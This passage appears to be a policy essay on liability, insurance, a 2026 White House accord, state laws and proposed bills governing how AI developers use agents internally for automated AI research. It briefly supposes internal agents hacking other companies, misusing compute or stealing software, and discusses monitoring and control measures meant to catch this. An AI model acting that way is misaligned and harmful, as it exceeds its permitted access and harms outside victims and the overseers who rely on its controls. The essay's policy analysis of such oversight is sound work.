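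The argument is strongest when outside work replaces what the company would have done anyway. It is weaker when outsiders find a cheaper method, since companies may then buy more safety than before. A company also benefits from getting good monitoring early if it would otherwise have built it two years later, after an accident.

Safety work that prevents visible accidents might also reduce the pressure for stronger measures, leaving overall safety about where it was. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, made companies and governments take the risks more seriously. But an accident can harm people who never accepted the risk, and nobody can be sure that a warning will come before a catastrophe or that governments will respond well to it. Publicizing the accidents and near misses that do occur is therefore a better way to maintain pressure than letting preventable ones happen.

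### Liability and insurance

If an internal agent hacks another company, the victim can sue the developer even though the developer never sold the agent. In the United States, strict liability for defective products generally covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so the victim would usually have to show that the developer had been negligent. Voluntary standards could matter because a court may treat accepted industry practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A developer that had promised to monitor its agents but hadn't done so would have a weak defense.

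Liability gives a developer a reason to contain its agents, but hardly any reason to slow down in general. A victim has to prove that the developer caused the harm, which might be possible for a hack but would be very difficult for harm from a general acceleration of AI. And, as Hay and Spier showed for consumer products, the threat of a lawsuit stops deterring once the damage exceeds what the defendant can pay.

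An insurer could reward precautions with lower premiums, but the discounts would probably be small. Suppose a policy covers $500 million of damage to outsiders, and better controls cut the annual chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The fair discount is $5 million a year, which would pay for a small monitoring team. It would not offset the loss of even 1% of Anthropic's revenue, since 1% is more than $670 million a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Insurers would also struggle to price such a policy, because few internal accidents have happened and one flaw could affect many policyholders at once.

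### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
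- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to make sure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

These commitments apply during training, so they cover some of the period before a model reaches customers. "Deployment" could reasonably include a company's own use, although the accord doesn't appear to set separate rules for internal use. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports.

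In December, the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

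The accord should increase the return on monitoring, because a company with good records of what its agents did will find an audit easier. But it does not increase the return on waiting before using a new model to develop its successor, because an auditor could report that all the controls work as intended even at a company that does this with every new model the day it is ready.

### Laws and proposals

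California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish safety frameworks that apply to internally deployed models, but neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has reviewed the rules on automated AI research, notes that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. SB 53 does protect some employees who report catastrophic dangers, which makes outsiders more likely to discover careless internal practices.

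Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports about internal models that have shown they can, unprompted, substantially speed up or automate AI research.

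Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, and lists automated research as something that could amplify other dangers. The proposal includes mandatory testing for this risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that the proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared the tests to the inspections that aircraft must pass. If the tests happened only before release, a company could already have used a model in its own research for months.

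In November, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A company that is already slowing down has a commercial reason to want this, because a rule that also binds its competitors costs it much less than acting alone. That commercial motive also makes rivals suspicious. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies.

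IFP proposes conditional thresholds instead of a general slowdown. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop guidelines that specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, how much human oversight they need and what should happen if a company crosses a threshold. IFP doesn't ask companies to commit to these guidelines yet. Conditional thresholds are easier to accept now, because a company that doubts automation will go far can expect never to reach one. But a company that does reach one will give up the most speed just when the guidelines begin to matter.

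Clymer and colleagues propose four minimum measures and two thresholds for having them ready. A developer reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, it should understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute. It reaches the second when agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. By then, it should keep its government promptly informed of catastrophic risks, and have security strong enough to prevent people and AI systems from stealing its software.

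Commercial incentives support some of these measures much more than others. Any developer wants to stop agents from wasting its compute and thieves from copying its models. But disclosing a dangerous discovery to the government earns nothing and may lead to restrictions. Understanding every important detail of automated research becomes more expensive as the research speeds up.

| Rule or proposal | Covers internal use? | Legally binding? |
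|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | Yes, if outsiders suffer harm | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, through published frameworks | Yes |
| White House accord | During training, and arguably internal deployment | No |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Only if Congress passes them |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Includes tests for automated research | No |
| IFP's thresholds | Yes | No |
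| Clymer and colleagues' minimum measures | Yes | No |

The binding rules in the table mostly concern disclosure or harm that has already happened. None of them requires a developer to wait before using a new model in its research.

Governments could also make slowing down less expensive. Under IFP's proposal, a company that crossed a threshold would move researchers and compute from risky automated research to safety research, defenses for society or products for customers. A company with more customers than it can serve could earn money from the chips it moved to products. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* suggests a discount on compute for developers that pass a safety audit. A 5% discount would save $500 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute. If the audit required a wait before internal use, the discount would pay developers for a measure that customers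 don't pay for.
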